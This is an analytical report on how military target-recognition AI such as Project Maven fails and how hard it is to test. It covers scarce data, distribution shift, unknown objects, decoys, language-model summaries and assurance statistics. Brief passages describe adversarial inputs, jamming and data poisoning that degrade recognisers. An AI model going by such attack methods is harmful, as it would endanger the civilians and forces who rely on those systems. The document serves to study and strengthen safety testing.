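For decades, researchers have compared radar recognisers on MSTAR, an American collection from 1995 with 14,557 images of ten vehicle types. Zhou and colleagues report that recent methods have nearly saturated it. They warn that it may not reflect real-world difficulty because it is small and covers a limited range of vehicles, scenes and imaging conditions. A near-perfect MSTAR score is therefore weak evidence that a recogniser will perform well on a battlefield.

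Newer collections are larger. ATRNet-STAR, from 2026, has 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types, but a moving army encounters many more types than that, most of them civilian. By contrast, one public set of aircraft images has only 144 images of two types.

Training data on enemy equipment is especially hard to collect. An air force can image its own tanks by radar from every direction, but it may have only a few satellite images of an enemy's newest launcher, taken from similar angles and in one season. Experts then have to label the images, and a model trained on their labels learns their mistakes too. Zhou and colleagues note that weak reflections, hidden parts and similar-looking types lead to omissions and mistakes in labeling.

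Overall accuracy can also hide the effect of the shortage. In a set of 990 trucks and ten launchers, a model that labels everything a truck is 99 per cent accurate and misses every launcher. Public ship and aircraft datasets are often imbalanced in this way, with many examples of common types and few of rare ones. A commander needs the error rate for each type, particularly for the rare ones that would justify firing.

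To get more training images, engineers can build a digital model of a launcher and calculate its radar image from thousands of angles. One public set contains 21,168 images made from computer models of 14 vehicle types. But the digital launcher is clean and undamaged, with no added equipment such as a fuel can tied to its side. Zhou and colleagues say that the gap between simulated and measured data often limits how directly engineers can use simulated data. A recognition model may learn patterns that exist only in the simulator, and relying on them would improve its score in a test on more simulated images.

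Another shortcut is to start with a network trained on ordinary photographs and adapt it to radar. This requires less radar data, but the features that help with photographs may not capture how a vehicle scatters radar waves.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct answers stay the same, as when a model trained on images of dogs on grass is given an image of a dog in a raincoat. In semantic shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes, typically because a new class appears, as when a model trained only on dogs and cats is given an image of a fox.

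Radar is prone to covariate shift. According to Zhou and colleagues, even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. A turned turret, added equipment, a different sensor resolution or partial cover can do the same. Researchers therefore test models under "standard" conditions, which are close to those of training, and "extended" conditions, which differ more. Models trained under standard conditions often do worse under extended ones, by an amount that depends on the model and on how much the conditions differ from those of training.

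A common cause of failure is that the model has learned a shortcut. If every launcher in the training images stood on concrete and every truck on grass, the model could tell them apart by the ground alone. It could then pass a test on similar images but fail to recognize a launcher in a field.

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, encountered scenes unlike its training videos as soon as it was deployed. Its director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said the location had more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that the videos had not shown. He said the model still worked, but the team needed to refine it during the first five days (news report reposted by the blog Deep Blue Horizon, 2017).

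Maven's algorithms, trained on desert scenes in the Middle East and Afghanistan, later struggled to recognise tanks in Ukraine's winter snow until engineers retrained them on new satellite images, according to the website AIChief, a secondary source. Retraining seems to have helped considerably, but it needs labelled images from the new location, so the model is likely to perform worst at the start of a campaign.

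Correcting the odds for a new mix of friends and enemies isn't enough when conditions also change the strength of the evidence. Suppose that in the desert a model flags 90 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of trucks, so a flag multiplies the odds of a launcher by 90. If snow changes those rates to 30 and 3 per cent, the correct multiplier is 10. A crew that still used 90 would overstate the evidence ninefold, even if it knew exactly how many launchers and trucks were in the area.

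Tamang and colleagues argue that a model should handle both kinds of shift by recognising familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions and rejecting new classes. These aims conflict because both kinds of shift produce images unlike those in training. The model should accept a tank under snow as a tank and reject a tractor it has never seen, but if engineers make it more tolerant of snow, it may also accept more tractors.

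### Objects of no known type

An ordinary classifier has to choose from its list of types. Open-set recognition adds the answer "none of the known types". A simple version works like this:

1. Engineers train a classifier on the known types.
2. They run it on examples of those types and record how confident it is in each answer.
3. They choose a threshold from these results, often the lowest confidence that any known example received.
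4. In use, the system accepts the classifier's answer if its confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise labels the object "unknown".

In the third step, one blurred picture of a tank that scored only 0.55 would lower the threshold to 0.55 for everything. Raising the threshold would reject more unknown objects, but also more real tanks.

Unknown objects that resemble a known type are a harder problem because they can score high, as *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes. The network has learned only the features that separate its known types from one another. If it separates tanks from trucks by their tracks and a long projecting arm, a tracked excavator has the features of a tank. The excavator can then pass the threshold and appear on the screen as a confident identification. An object that resembles no known type is easier to reject, but a crew would be less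 likely to fire at it anyway.

Zhao and colleagues tried to detect unknown target types by making several copies of a trained network, adding small random changes to each, and comparing the copies' average answer with the original's. The difference tended to be larger for known types than for unknown ones. The two groups overlapped when unknown samples closely resembled known ones, so the team added two more classifiers to sort the doubtful cases.

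They compared the result with existing methods on three sets of network traffic from industrial control systems, treating half of the classes in each set as unknown. The table gives the share of unknown samples each method detected.

| Method | SCADA data | GAS data | ELECTRA data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 80% | 54% | 49% |
| GradBP-1 | 94% | 34% | 99.8% |
| GradBP-2 | 99.9% | 28% | 99.8% |
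| OVRN-CD | 99.9% | 16% | 81% |
| MGPL | 53% | 82% | 99% |
| PostMax | 99.98% | 31% | 98% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 89% | 100% |

These data sets don't contain images of vehicles, so the percentages can't be applied to a target recogniser. The variation between data sets is the more useful finding. OVRN-CD caught nearly every unknown in one data set and about one in six in another, and nobody could have predicted the second result from the first. A weapons programme that tested its recogniser on one collection of unfamiliar vehicles would be just as unsure how it would perform on the next.

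A method can catch most unknowns by rejecting almost everything. On the SCADA data, PostMax missed hardly any unknown samples, but it correctly recognised only 32 per cent of the known ones. On a ship, a recogniser that performed similarly would often label real missiles "unknown".

The new method did better on both counts, but under favourable conditions. The researchers tuned it for each data set using a fifth of the samples from the classes that were meant to be unknown. Engineers would have no such samples of a vehicle they had never heard of. The method also learns from a batch of incoming data before giving its final answers, whereas a crew may have only a few seconds to identify a single object. Without the two added classifiers, overall accuracy on the GAS data fell from 95 to 73 per cent.

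On the GAS data, even the best method labelled about one unknown in nine as a known type. If 200 vehicles of unknown type drove through an area, a recogniser that flagged 89 per cent of them as unknown would mislabel about 22. One that flagged 16 per cent would mislabel 168. How many of these would be wrongly identified as hostile depends on whether they resemble weapons or trucks.

Correctly labeling a target "unknown" can still be unsafe. The label does not protect an unfamiliar airliner under "weapons free" orders, which allow firing at any target not identified as friendly. Monitors that hold fire on unfamiliar inputs can help only if the rest of the system also waits when a target is "unknown".

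### Camouflage, decoys and deception

An opponent, unlike the weather, will look for the conditions in which a recogniser fails. Camouflage hides or changes the features that the model uses, which mainly causes it to miss hostile targets. Zhou and colleagues recount that the first studies of complete radar recognition systems already reported separate probabilities of detection for camouflaged and uncamouflaged targets. A single average over both would depend on the proportion of camouflaged targets in the test.

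Decoys cause the opposite error, false alarms, and can make a recogniser too unreliable to use even if it detects real targets as well as before. For example, a model that flags 90 per cent of real launchers and 60 per cent of decoys would flag nine of ten launchers and 18 of 30 decoys, so only a third of its alarms would be right. On a test range without decoys, the same model might have produced no false alarms. Attacking a decoy wastes a weapon, reveals where it was fired from, and can kill people if the decoy is near a house.

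In late 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, it went on to develop the Maven Smart System. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that in the first exercise, soldiers and marines used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open. Finding it was a success because it was the intended target, but the same detection would be an error in a war where the enemy had put the tank out as bait. The exercise did not test whether the algorithm could tell an inflatable tank from a real one.

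Deliberate deception can also make a model fail far more often than its measured error rate. If a model is wrong on 1 per cent of ordinary images, an opponent who learns which inputs cause those errors can present them every time. Zhou and colleagues list jamming, other electronic countermeasures and small deliberate alterations to the input among the things that can degrade radar recognition. Accuracy on undisturbed images gives little indication of how far it would fall under these conditions. Copies of one model make the same errors, so a deception that works against one will probably work against them all.

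### What is public about Maven's accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for a fielded recogniser, Maven, come from Katrina Manson's early 2024 article for Bloomberg. She reported that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, and below 30 per cent for Maven in snow.

These numbers measure how often Maven recognised a real tank. They don't include how often it mistook something else for a tank, which a commander would need to know to judge the risk to civilians. They are also more than two years old. Computer vision has improved since then, and Maven's models may have too, but there seem to be no newer public figures.

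A model that scores lower than a person can still help that person find targets. If Maven's misses were unrelated to the person's, the two together would overlook 16 per cent of the 40 per cent of tanks that Maven misses, or about 6 per cent of all the tanks. In practice both would probably struggle with the same tanks, such as those covered in snow, so the gain would be smaller. The combined results would also include the false alarms of both, unless someone checked them.

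Earlier figures are harder to reconcile. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites the news site Defense One's figure of about 80 per cent accuracy a week into the first combat trials. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's later book on Maven, says that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The two figures may measure different things. If a model finds 80 of 100 real objects and also flags 100 patches of scrub, it has found 80 per cent of the objects, but 56 per cent of its detections are false. "Accuracy" could mean either the share of objects found or the share of detections that are correct, so there is good reason to distrust accuracy figures given without a definition.

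The soldiers' reactions were mixed. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia first found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, during a raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom nobody watching the video had seen. In the published comparison for 2024, the machine did worse than humans on tanks, although a member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

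Better recognition would also not guarantee fewer civilian deaths, since commanders might use it to carry out more strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia had reduced harm. The version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), also found no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. Civilian harm rose, but this does not show that Maven was the cause. The number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time, and the software is unlikely to have misled the operators who unplugged it. But the investigation weakens the claim that the technology's benefits have already been demonstrated.

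### Failure modes in engagement aids

A recogniser is only one part of the system that leads to a launch. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), by five students at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, examines how the whole system might fail. The students divided an air-defence engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the kill, then looked for hazards in three imagined scenarios.

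Their ship self-defence scenario deals most directly with recognition. The team drew one tree of causes for a hostile attack that gets through and another for an attack on a non-hostile target, and traced both outcomes to training data. This fits the failures described above, since a model trained on too few examples of a new missile may miss it, and a model trained on too few airliners may mistake an airliner for a missile. Adding only missile data could reduce the first error and increase the second.

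The other two scenarios concern failures that could occur even if the recogniser were right. In ballistic missile defence, the operator does not trust the aid and may reject good advice, the reverse of the Patriot crews' problem. In the defence of a wider area, the hazard is a bias between strategic and theatre priorities. Cruz and colleagues also warn that an aid may choose the wrong action when another AI system disagrees with it, and so let a threat through. Designers who add a second model as a check therefore have to decide what the system should do when the two conflict and there is no time to ask anyone.

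The students drew on their own experience, including work at the Missile Defense Agency and service in the Marine Corps, and rated the risks with a standard government framework. They did not measure how often any of the failures occurs, so their analysis is a list of things to test.

*Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Navy, identified three basic sources of danger. The first is the nature of AI systems, which the study describes as non-deterministic, complex and adaptive. That description is too broad for many recognisers, because a network whose parameters are fixed will normally give the same answer to the same image every time. Such a network is hard to trust because nobody can easily predict its answer to a new image.

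The second source is data, which must represent the operation and be free of bias and corruption. The study mentions that an adversary could plant false examples in a training set, so that the model is already flawed when it reaches a ship. The third is the relationship between operators and machines, including how much each decision should be automated. Johnson and colleagues conclude that very short deadlines may require more automation. That is often true, but the system would then depend most on the recogniser when a person has the least chance to notice a failure.

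The study groups the remedies into inherently safe designs, safety reserves, mechanisms that let a system fail safely, and procedures for operators. Only some of these make the recogniser more accurate, and the rest are meant to limit the damage when it is wrong.

### How language models fail differently

Maven now includes large language models as well as image-recognition models. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes the recognition models, which find and label objects, from the Maven Smart System, the software that displays their detections alongside other intelligence. The language models are part of that software. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS says they can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and propose courses of action.

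An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so testers can show it 1,000 labelled pictures and count how many tanks it classified as trucks. A language model that summarises reports can write almost anything, so its errors can't be tabulated this way. It may invent a detail that appears in none of the reports. It may also drop a qualification, turning "possible launcher, partly hidden" into "launcher". The summary is then wrong even though every word in it has a basis in the reports.

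A language model that summarises a recogniser's output can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the recogniser mistakes a water truck for a launcher in three frames of one video. The language model might describe this as three detections that confirm one another. If each detection alone would multiply the odds of a launcher by five, treating them as independent multiplies the odds by 125. But the three frames share the same camera, angle and mistake, so the true multiplier may be little more than five. An analyst is more likely to miss this in a written summary than in detections marked on the video, because they may never look at the frames.

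A classifier's confidence score may be badly calibrated, but engineers can compare it with outcomes and correct it. When a language model writes "highly likely", the phrase has no fixed numerical meaning, and rewording the question may produce a different phrase. Many such models also choose their words partly at random, so two analysts who ask the same question can get different answers.

Ranking adds another problem, because a target list has no single correct order. Someone may later establish whether an object was a launcher, but whether it is more important than a radar station depends on the commander's plan, the weapons available and the harm to bystanders. A model can identify every object correctly and still put the wrong one at the top. Testers could at least check whether the order changes when they shuffle the reports or reword them without changing the facts.

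Most of the published measurements are of speed. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. The higher rate is an average of one target every 17 seconds. If 2 per cent of the targets were wrong at both speeds, daily errors would rise from 20 to 100. Manson also says that the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly eroding, but this is a reporter's judgement, not a measured rate.

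CSIS describes similar gains and says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rates to support that. It reports that about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people. This is impressive evidence of saved labour, but it doesn't show how many targets the system identified correctly. No public test seems to have measured how often a language model misdescribes a target or ranks one wrongly.

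## How much testing would show that a model is safe enough

If a weapons programme's recogniser makes no mistakes in testing, that result may be strong or weak evidence that it is safe, depending on how many trials the testers ran and how closely those trials resembled combat.

### Counting error-free trials

If a model gets each trial wrong with probability p, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting n trials right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim an error rate below p with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials that a model with an error rate of exactly p would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

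n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

For small p, this is close to 3 ÷ p. Testers who decide in advance to tolerate one error need more trials.

| Claimed error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

A model that only just meets the claim will probably fail the test. A model with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000 has a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a true error rate of about 1 in 28,000.

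Testers also need to count false hostiles and missed hostiles separately, because a false hostile can occur only when the object is harmless, and a missed hostile only when it is hostile. Harmless objects are plentiful near any airport. But 3,000 trials for missed hostiles would require 3,000 attacks or good imitations of them, and few navies could afford to fire that many target missiles.

In Iraq, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties over 30 days. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a replacement would shoot down friendly aircraft at a lower rate, testers would need about 61,000 friendly flights without an error, roughly one and a half times as many as the coalition flew.

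### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Civil aviation commonly requires that critical aircraft systems suffer less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Two papers from 1993 explain why nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. One of them, Butler and Finelli's NASA study *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for it to fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

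Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the testing enough, because the common bugs show up first and the rare ones remain. One experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Extending that trend, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found similar diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold.

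They also calculated that, with no other evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000. An engineer who expects a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must have been almost as confident of them before the test.

Redundancy does not get round the problem, because separately built recognisers can fail on the same inputs. Two recognisers that are each wrong once in 1,000 trials will both be wrong only once in a million if their errors are independent. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose that 1 per cent of tracks are hard, and that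 each recogniser gets a tenth of those wrong and makes no other mistakes. Each is still wrong on 1 track in 1,000, but both are wrong on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their errors were independent. To show that both are wrong only once in a million trials, testers would still need 3 million trials.

A combat recogniser may not need failure rates as low as aviation's, and the two papers are less discouraging about verifying higher ones. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can verify even very low rates if a system receives inputs rarely and each test is quick. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, whereas an air-defence recogniser might have to identify a few hundred objects a day. At a tenth of a second each, a computer could replay 3 million recorded encounters in three and a half days. Collecting 3 million different encounters and establishing what each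 object really was would be harder.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require a figure, and a programme that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

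Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to count earlier evidence as a number of error-free trials, so that they need fewer new ones. If tests of a closely related model count as 2,000 trials, the programme needs only about 1,000 more to claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000. For a claim of one in a million, the same evidence reduces the number of trials needed by less than a tenth of a per cent.

The figure of 2,000 also needs justification. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose previous products had all met their targets. If there were n such products and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After five successes, the next product still has a one-in-seven chance of failing. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a good track record with a long error-free test raises confidence, but not dramatically.

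Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, proposed a method designed for learned classifiers. It divides the possible inputs into small regions and, in outline, adds up

share of use that falls in the region × share of the region's inputs that the model gets wrong.

The first factor comes from the operational profile, which describes the situations a system will meet and how often. Engineers estimate the second by making small changes to an input and counting how many of the altered versions the model misclassifies.

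Suppose a drone classifier is wrong on 0.1 per cent of tracks over open country and 2 per cent near an airfield. If 5 per cent of its tracks are near the airfield, its overall error rate is about 0.2 per cent. If half are, the same model's error rate is just over 1 per cent.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle, among other cases, but not on a weapon. The method makes good use of scarce tests if engineers know the profile, but armed forces usually don't know it when they are planning for a war that has not started.

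### Why the formula underestimates the trials needed for war

The formula assumes independent trials drawn at random from the situations the model will meet. Wartime testing tends to break both assumptions.

Testers often count images or radar frames, but successive frames of one flight share the same aircraft, weather and viewing angle. If the model gets the first frame right, it will probably get the next one right too. A standard correction divides the number of frames by

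1 + (frames per flight − 1) × correlation,

where the correlation measures how closely the errors within one flight go together. Take 3,000 error-free frames from 30 flights, with 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5. They are worth only about 59 independent trials. The testers thought they had shown an error rate below 0.1 per cent, but they have shown only that it is below about 5 per cent.

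The operational profile is also a guess about the future. Error-free trials in peacetime exercises are evidence only of reliability under those conditions, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers could not use failure data from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. A war can change the profile within days, as civilian flights disappear, new drones arrive and allies bring unfamiliar aircraft. More trials drawn from the old mix do not protect against this kind of distribution shift.

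Random sampling is even less realistic when an enemy keeps presenting the inputs that fool a model. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70 per cent on a well-known benchmark of deliberately altered images. A target recogniser may do better or worse. Testers therefore need a team that looks for inputs that fool the model, but if the team finds none, no formula converts that result into an error rate.

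Simulation can supply millions of trials cheaply, but they are only as good as the simulator. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out some real effect, such as sea spray on a lens, that would make the model wrong once in 100 encounters. The expected error rate is at least 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, however many simulated trials the model passes. Beyond a few thousand simulated trials, flying real aircraft to check the simulator would be more informative than running more simulations.

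Retraining creates a different model, so the old test results no longer apply directly. Littlewood and Strigini warned that, in conventional software, there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long run without failures. An air force that retrained a model every week and ran 3,000 new trials each time would need 156,000 trials a year. It could rerun the same recorded trials instead, but if developers see the results each time, they will gradually fit the model to those recordings, and its score will rise more than its actual performance.

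### How selective reporting inflates accuracy

In statistics, "p-hacking" means trying different analyses or data until one gives the desired result. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) applied the idea to counter-drone radar through two imagined cases.

In one example, a start-up wins a government tender because its drone detector scores best in both urban and rural tests. The start-up does not mention that all its training and test data came from fixed-wing drones. At a large public event, attackers use a drone with rotors, and the system fails to detect it. Nobody intends to deceive, but the reported accuracy does not apply to a very common kind of drone.

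The other case involves deliberate manipulation. A military buyer requires at least 85 per cent accuracy, and the manufacturer delivers a model that meets the figure. The buyer later asks how the company developed and tested the model, but the company refuses to say, citing trade secrets. All the training data came from clear, dry days, and an employee had manipulated the data to reach the required accuracy. During a hailstorm the radar triggers too early and the commander responds at the wrong moment, leaving no time to reload before the attackers destroy the base.

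These stories show how such a failure could happen, but they contain no measurements, so they don't show how common it is. An honest company could easily get the same result by chance. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and tests each on a different set of 100 images. There is a 94 per cent chance that at least one scores 85 or more. If the company submits that version with its test score, the buyer will believe the model has met the requirement. On a fresh set of images, it would most likely score around 80.

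An 85 per cent threshold is also weak. It permits about one wrong answer in seven, and 19 error-free trials would be enough to support it with 95 per cent confidence.

Janssens and Middeldorp want developers to register their research design in advance, including later updates, and to explain what data they chose and what errors it may contain. A buyer could write this into the contract. The company would then have to name its measures, test conditions and grounds for excluding data before seeing any results, and afterwards disclose how many versions it tried. Registration would have exposed the missing rotor drones only if somebody had read the document and noticed. The buyer would be better protected if it kept its own test data and never showed them to the company.

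The paper also contends that a model's level of accuracy matters less than whether the reported figure can be trusted. This is only partly right. A buyer should prefer a reliable measurement of 80 per cent to an invented figure of 95 per cent, but 80 per cent may still be far too low to rely on when deciding whether to fire.

### An assurance case for a drone-defence classifier

An assurance case presents a claim and its evidence together so that other people can challenge them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. In this framework, written by a team from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that work for it, the main claim is always that a system operating within its defined scope will achieve its purpose "without introducing unacceptable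 risks".

The table sets out a short case for an imaginary classifier that helps defend an air base against drones. All the results are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless objects "attack drone" and misses fewer than 1 in 20 attack drones. |
| Limits of use | One base, by day or night, but not in hail or heavy rain. Six known types of attack drone. Advice only, to an operator who also sees transponder replies and the flight schedule. |
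| Evidence | Over a year, the classifier made no false "attack drone" label on 3,000 separate harmless tracks. It missed none of 60 test flights, ten by each drone type. A team independent of the developer collected and labelled the data. |
| Gaps | Only 12 of the harmless tracks were light aircraft, and none were the base's own drones. Nobody tested decoys, jamming or a seventh type of attack drone. The results cover one version of the model. |

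The evidence supports both numbers in the claim if the tracks were independent and typical of the base. But most of the 3,000 harmless tracks were birds, and the most serious mistake is firing at a light aircraft with people aboard. Twelve error-free trials with light aircraft show only that the error rate for them is below about 22 per cent. Similarly, ten flights by one type of drone show only that the classifier misses fewer than 26 per cent of that type.

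At 12 light aircraft a year, the base would need about 250 years to record 3,000. It could use recordings from a busier airfield if it can show that the radar and surroundings are similar enough. It would probably do better to protect light aircraft another way, for example by requiring the operator to check with air traffic control before firing at anything large enough to carry a person.

The case therefore supports using the classifier to advise an operator who makes that check, but not to fire automatically. A programme manager who quoted only the claim would hide the reason for that restriction. Even the advisory use depends on people respecting the limits. If the classifier has to detect whether the weather is within those limits, it can make errors there too.

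Kapusta and colleagues' process continues after fielding. Operators and engineers monitor the system, collect incident reports and reassess the system at intervals and after major changes. The researchers expect retraining to be a common change. However, the framework does not set acceptable levels of performance or risk, or prescribe how to test for them. A programme could produce every required document and still have weak evidence, so the result depends heavily on who reviews the case.

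### Learning assurance in civil aviation and in military use

Civil aviation has tried to control how engineers build a learned model as well as how well it performs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Daedalean, a company it worked with, introduced a W-shaped development process in 2020. Aircraft engineers traditionally work down one side of a V, from requirements to detailed design, and up the other, testing each level. The W joins two of these together:

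1. Engineers define the function, its safety requirements and its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it must work.
2. They turn these into requirements for data, then collect the data and divide them into separate sets for training and testing.
3. They train the model and verify it on data it has not seen.
4. They build the trained model into the aircraft's software and hardware, then verify it again.

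Separate test data are essential. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) write in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that test data may include cases chosen to probe a weakness, which would be out of place in the training set.

An industry committee has been writing a standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, based on the W-shaped process. The standard was still a draft in 2025, when *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by the Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, examined whether the process would suit military aircraft. The paper applied the early stages of the process to two hypothetical systems. One finds a receiving aircraft in images from a refuelling tanker's camera. The other recognises vehicles, buildings and weapons in infrared images from a drone and passes the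 results to a human operator.

They found that the process could be applied to both, but that military conditions weaken its basis. A customer may keep details of its missions secret, so the developer may define the wrong operating conditions, collect the wrong data and verify the model against the wrong requirements. Secrecy also makes real images scarce. In target recognition, an enemy can use decoys and infrared jammers, and conditions may change so quickly that the model is soon out of date.

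Their proposed remedies are to involve the customer in training, generate synthetic data, train and test against deliberate deception, and update the model continually. Continual updating fits the civil process badly because each update made on the ground could require new certification, and military updates may come more often than the process was designed for. The draft standard does not cover models that keep learning in use.

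The target-recognition example also shows how a requirement can get lost. The system has to work in desert, mountain, urban, coastal and forested regions. The more detailed requirements leave out desert and call for images split equally among snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and urban areas. The example is only an illustration, and the reviews that the process requires ought to catch such a mistake in a real project. If they did not, the model could pass every test without being trained or tested on any desert images.

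The safety grade is more worrying. De Cacqueray and colleagues gave the refuelling function assurance level D, the second lowest in aviation, and target recognition level E, the lowest. They reasoned that target recognition does not inherently have safety effects because a human operator makes the decision, but they still recommended using the learning-assurance process for it. If the same recogniser's labels informed a decision to fire, its criticality index under MIL-STD-882E would be 1 or 2, the two strictest levels. Civil aircraft assessments mainly address danger to the aircraft and the people aboard, and mislabelling a truck endangers neither. A programme that borrowed the civil grade along with the civil process could overlook the people near the target, who are most at risk.

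### The National Academies' conclusions and American test capacity

The National Academies were more pessimistic than the Airbus engineers about whether careful development is enough. In a 2025 study of safety-critical systems, including cars, medical devices and weapons, they concluded that learned components do not yet meet the standards for such systems. The statistical methods behind these components give too little weight to rare events, and nobody can guarantee that a component will work equally well in every condition it is meant for.

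The committee's main proposal is to set and verify an accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm. This would prevent good results on common cases from hiding poor ones on rare cases, as the 3,000 bird-filled tracks did at the imaginary air base. It would also require a lot of testing. The Airbus example has five environments, three times of day and four seasons, which make 60 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in each combination would take about 180,000 independent error-free trials in total.

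Even that would leave out objects that nobody has thought of. To estimate how well a model detects unfamiliar objects, testers hold back some types during training and present them later. The estimate is valid only if those types resemble the unfamiliar objects the model will encounter in use, and the committee found that nobody can check this before deployment. The committee therefore wants systems to detect new kinds of object in service, and engineers to collect data on them and retrain the model. For a weapon, some of the evidence will therefore come from combat, after the model has begun to influence decisions to fire.

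The National Academies do not rule out learned models in dangerous work, but they recommend that systems act cautiously when a model is uncertain, as a self-driving car can slow down and take a closer look. A ship cannot gain time this way, because it cannot slow down an incoming missile. The committee also notes that the tolerable level of risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use, so a navy may reasonably accept an error rate that an airline would not. It would still need trials to show what the model's error rate is. Models have improved since the study, and a better model is more likely to pass its trials, but it needs just as many error-free trials to support the same claim.

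The committee wants the people who verify a model to be separate from those who build it, and to collect their own data. In the United States, the armed services have their own operational test agencies, and Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee the testing of major weapons. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions.

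The services' agencies run most of the trials and the order did not close their ranges, so headcount is an imperfect measure of test capacity. But the central office reviews whether the trials are adequate, and learned models make that review harder. Its staff have to judge whether 3,000 frames count as 3,000 trials or 59, whether the scenarios match a plausible war, and whether results for one version of a model still apply to the next. With half the people, the office will have to spend less time on each system or examine fewer systems.

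## Safeguards that must work within seconds

Testing leaves some errors undiscovered, so engineers add safeguards for when a recogniser is wrong. For most dangerous machines, the last safeguard is to stop. A train whose controller fails can brake and wait for a mechanic. An air defence system has no similarly safe option, because stopping may let a missile through and continuing to fire may kill the wrong people.

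### Choosing a default without a safe state

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment. Armed weapons are therefore unsafe in storage but safe when engaging a target, "except to the enemy". The guide covers unmanned systems, but the definition suits a crewed ship equally well. Engineers must still decide what each system should do when its recogniser fails.

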